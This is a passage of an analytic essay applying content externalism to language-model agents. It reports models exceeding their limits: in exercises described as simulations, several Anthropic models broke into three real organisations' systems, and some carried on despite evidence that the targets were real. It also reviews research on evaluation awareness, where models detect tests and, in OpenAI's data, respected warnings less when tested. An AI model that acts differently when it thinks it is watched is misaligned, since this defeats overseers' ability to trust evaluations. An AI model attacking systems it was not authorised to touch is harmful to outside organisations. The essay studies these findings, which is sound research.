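Boghossian's case applies only if the agent stays in the new environment for a while, since Burge doesn't think a switch changes contents immediately. After the agent has worked at a new company for months, its word "exports" may have acquired that company's meaning. The agent couldn't discover this by comparing its old notes with its new ones, because the sentences could be the same. The company's deployment records would be much more useful.

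McKinsey's reasoning wouldn't help the agent either, even if it were sound. Suppose someone trains the agent on Earth and restarts it on Twin Earth. The agent could conclude from "I am thinking about water" at most that water, or people who talked about water, existed where its words came from. It couldn't tell from this whether the nearest lake contains water.

Burge's reply is also difficult to apply to a language model, because his guarantee requires the report to contain the thought it reports. When a model outputs "I think the folder is empty", the activations that produce the sentence may not be the ones that lead to its next command. The sentence could then be false as a report of the state that guides the agent. Researchers need experiments to find out how closely a model's statements about itself match its other states, and some of the best evidence concerns whether models know that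 someone is testing them.

### Telling a test from real use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If the inputs in a test and in real use matched exactly, no model could do better than guessing. In practice they differ. For example, a simulated tool may give inconsistent replies, or a request may look designed to provoke a particular response. Developers worry about evaluation awareness because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so the results may not predict its behaviour in real use.

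Researchers usually measure this ability by *AUROC*. The model scores each conversation by how much it looks like a test, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked twelve models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was a real task or an assessment, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models they tested each did better than the same company's older models.

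Some of this may come from recognising a writing style. In a separate experiment, the models rated real conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other companies' models, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

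Other evidence suggests that some models recognize the format of a test rather than whether they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models. On ordinary chat records, 24 of them distinguished tests from real use better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The researchers then varied the prompts' format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. This model classified real requests as tests when they were in benchmark format.

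The disjunction problem applies here too, because an activation pattern that occurs both in tests and in real requests that look like tests might represent either *this is a test* or *this looks like a benchmark question*.

### What models say about being tested

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' replies with their activations. They found a direction in each model's activations by contrasting prompts that mentioned a real user with prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated real users' prompts from those in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness. How test-like a prompt looked in the activations was only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned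 testing, with correlations below 0.19 in absolute value.

Adding the direction to the activations of four of the models made them mention testing more, so the direction has some connection with what models say. But chats and benchmark questions also differ in format, so the direction may partly track format rather than testing. Either way, a model's failure to mention testing is poor evidence that it has not distinguished a test from a chat.

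Newer and larger models mention testing far more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI compared how six of its models reasoned in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real cases from its programming tool, Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. Models therefore sometimes mistake real use for a test.

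All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. OpenAI's researchers matched the tests with real cases only roughly, so the size of this gap is uncertain. What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred its purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

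There is conflicting evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models which say they are being tested behave much as they would otherwise. The effect may be larger in newer models. In a tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate went from 57% to 53%, and the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment used only one task, and it tested how the models respond to being told about a test, not whether they can detect one.

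Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness in its own audits, using tools that examine a model's internals. Its graders judged that awareness of a test had shaped at least one choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% of those for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

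### When the surroundings were real

Models can make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) discloses that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

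Anthropic wrote in July that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. Its later account describes what each model appeared to take its surroundings to be:

| Model | What it took its surroundings to be | What it did |
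|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | a simulation, according to its repeated statements | continued, after briefly considering that the internet might be real |
| An internal research model | a replica of the whole internet, and later a real company | stopped when it recognised the company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's summary gives no account of this | broke into outside systems |

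Anthropic had not yet investigated the fourth incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6, as thoroughly as the others.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its reasoning steps. The copies had the same weights, so the difference came from the context. The research model was less one-sided. It counted 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating about where it was, compared with 66% for copies that saw each piece separately.

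Anthropic doubts whether Mythos 5 believed what it said, and Burge's account can't settle this. At most, the account guarantees that a model which thinks "I am thinking that this is a simulation" is having a thought with that content. The model's answers to questions give some reason for Anthropic's doubt. When Anthropic paused the record and asked whether the model's actions could cause real harm, the model acknowledged this possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question said that the answer would be private.

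Anthropic also replayed the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. At one important step, the model then said its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer evidence. When a line in the output stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated alternative. These results fit either a model that still thought a simulation was likely or one that cared too little about the risk of being wrong.

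Examining the model's activations did not settle the question. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into sentences. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these the tool's output described them as real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes fabricated.

The research model's decision to stop is also weaker evidence about its beliefs than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic presented that decision as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised the company, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so one run was a poor predictor of what even the same model would do from the same point.

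### Reference, truth and effects

Suppose a model goes through exactly the same internal states in two runs, one on the real internet and one in a properly sealed exercise where every reply happens to match the real one. In both runs it thinks "This server is simulated" and sends the same command.

| | Sealed exercise | Real internet |
|---|---|---|
| What "this server" refers to | a machine in the exercise | a company's machine |
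| Whether the thought is true | true | false |
| What the command does | changes the exercise | harms the company |

Only the difference in reference bears directly on externalism about content. But an internalist can treat "this server" like Alfred's "this apple", so a better case for externalism would need a word such as "water" or "exports".

The difference in truth is compatible with both views, because the same content can be true in one environment and false in another. The difference in effects doesn't require the model to have thoughts, since a simple program that sent the same command would do the same harm.

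Anthropic's incidents therefore don't support externalism, although in each one a model misjudged its surroundings or what it was permitted to attack. They also didn't involve matching states, because the models kept encountering evidence on the real internet that a sealed exercise would probably have lacked, and separate copies of the models could recognise much of it. A model in a perfectly matched exercise would have no such evidence, and it couldn't work out whose server it was attacking by examining its own thoughts more carefully.
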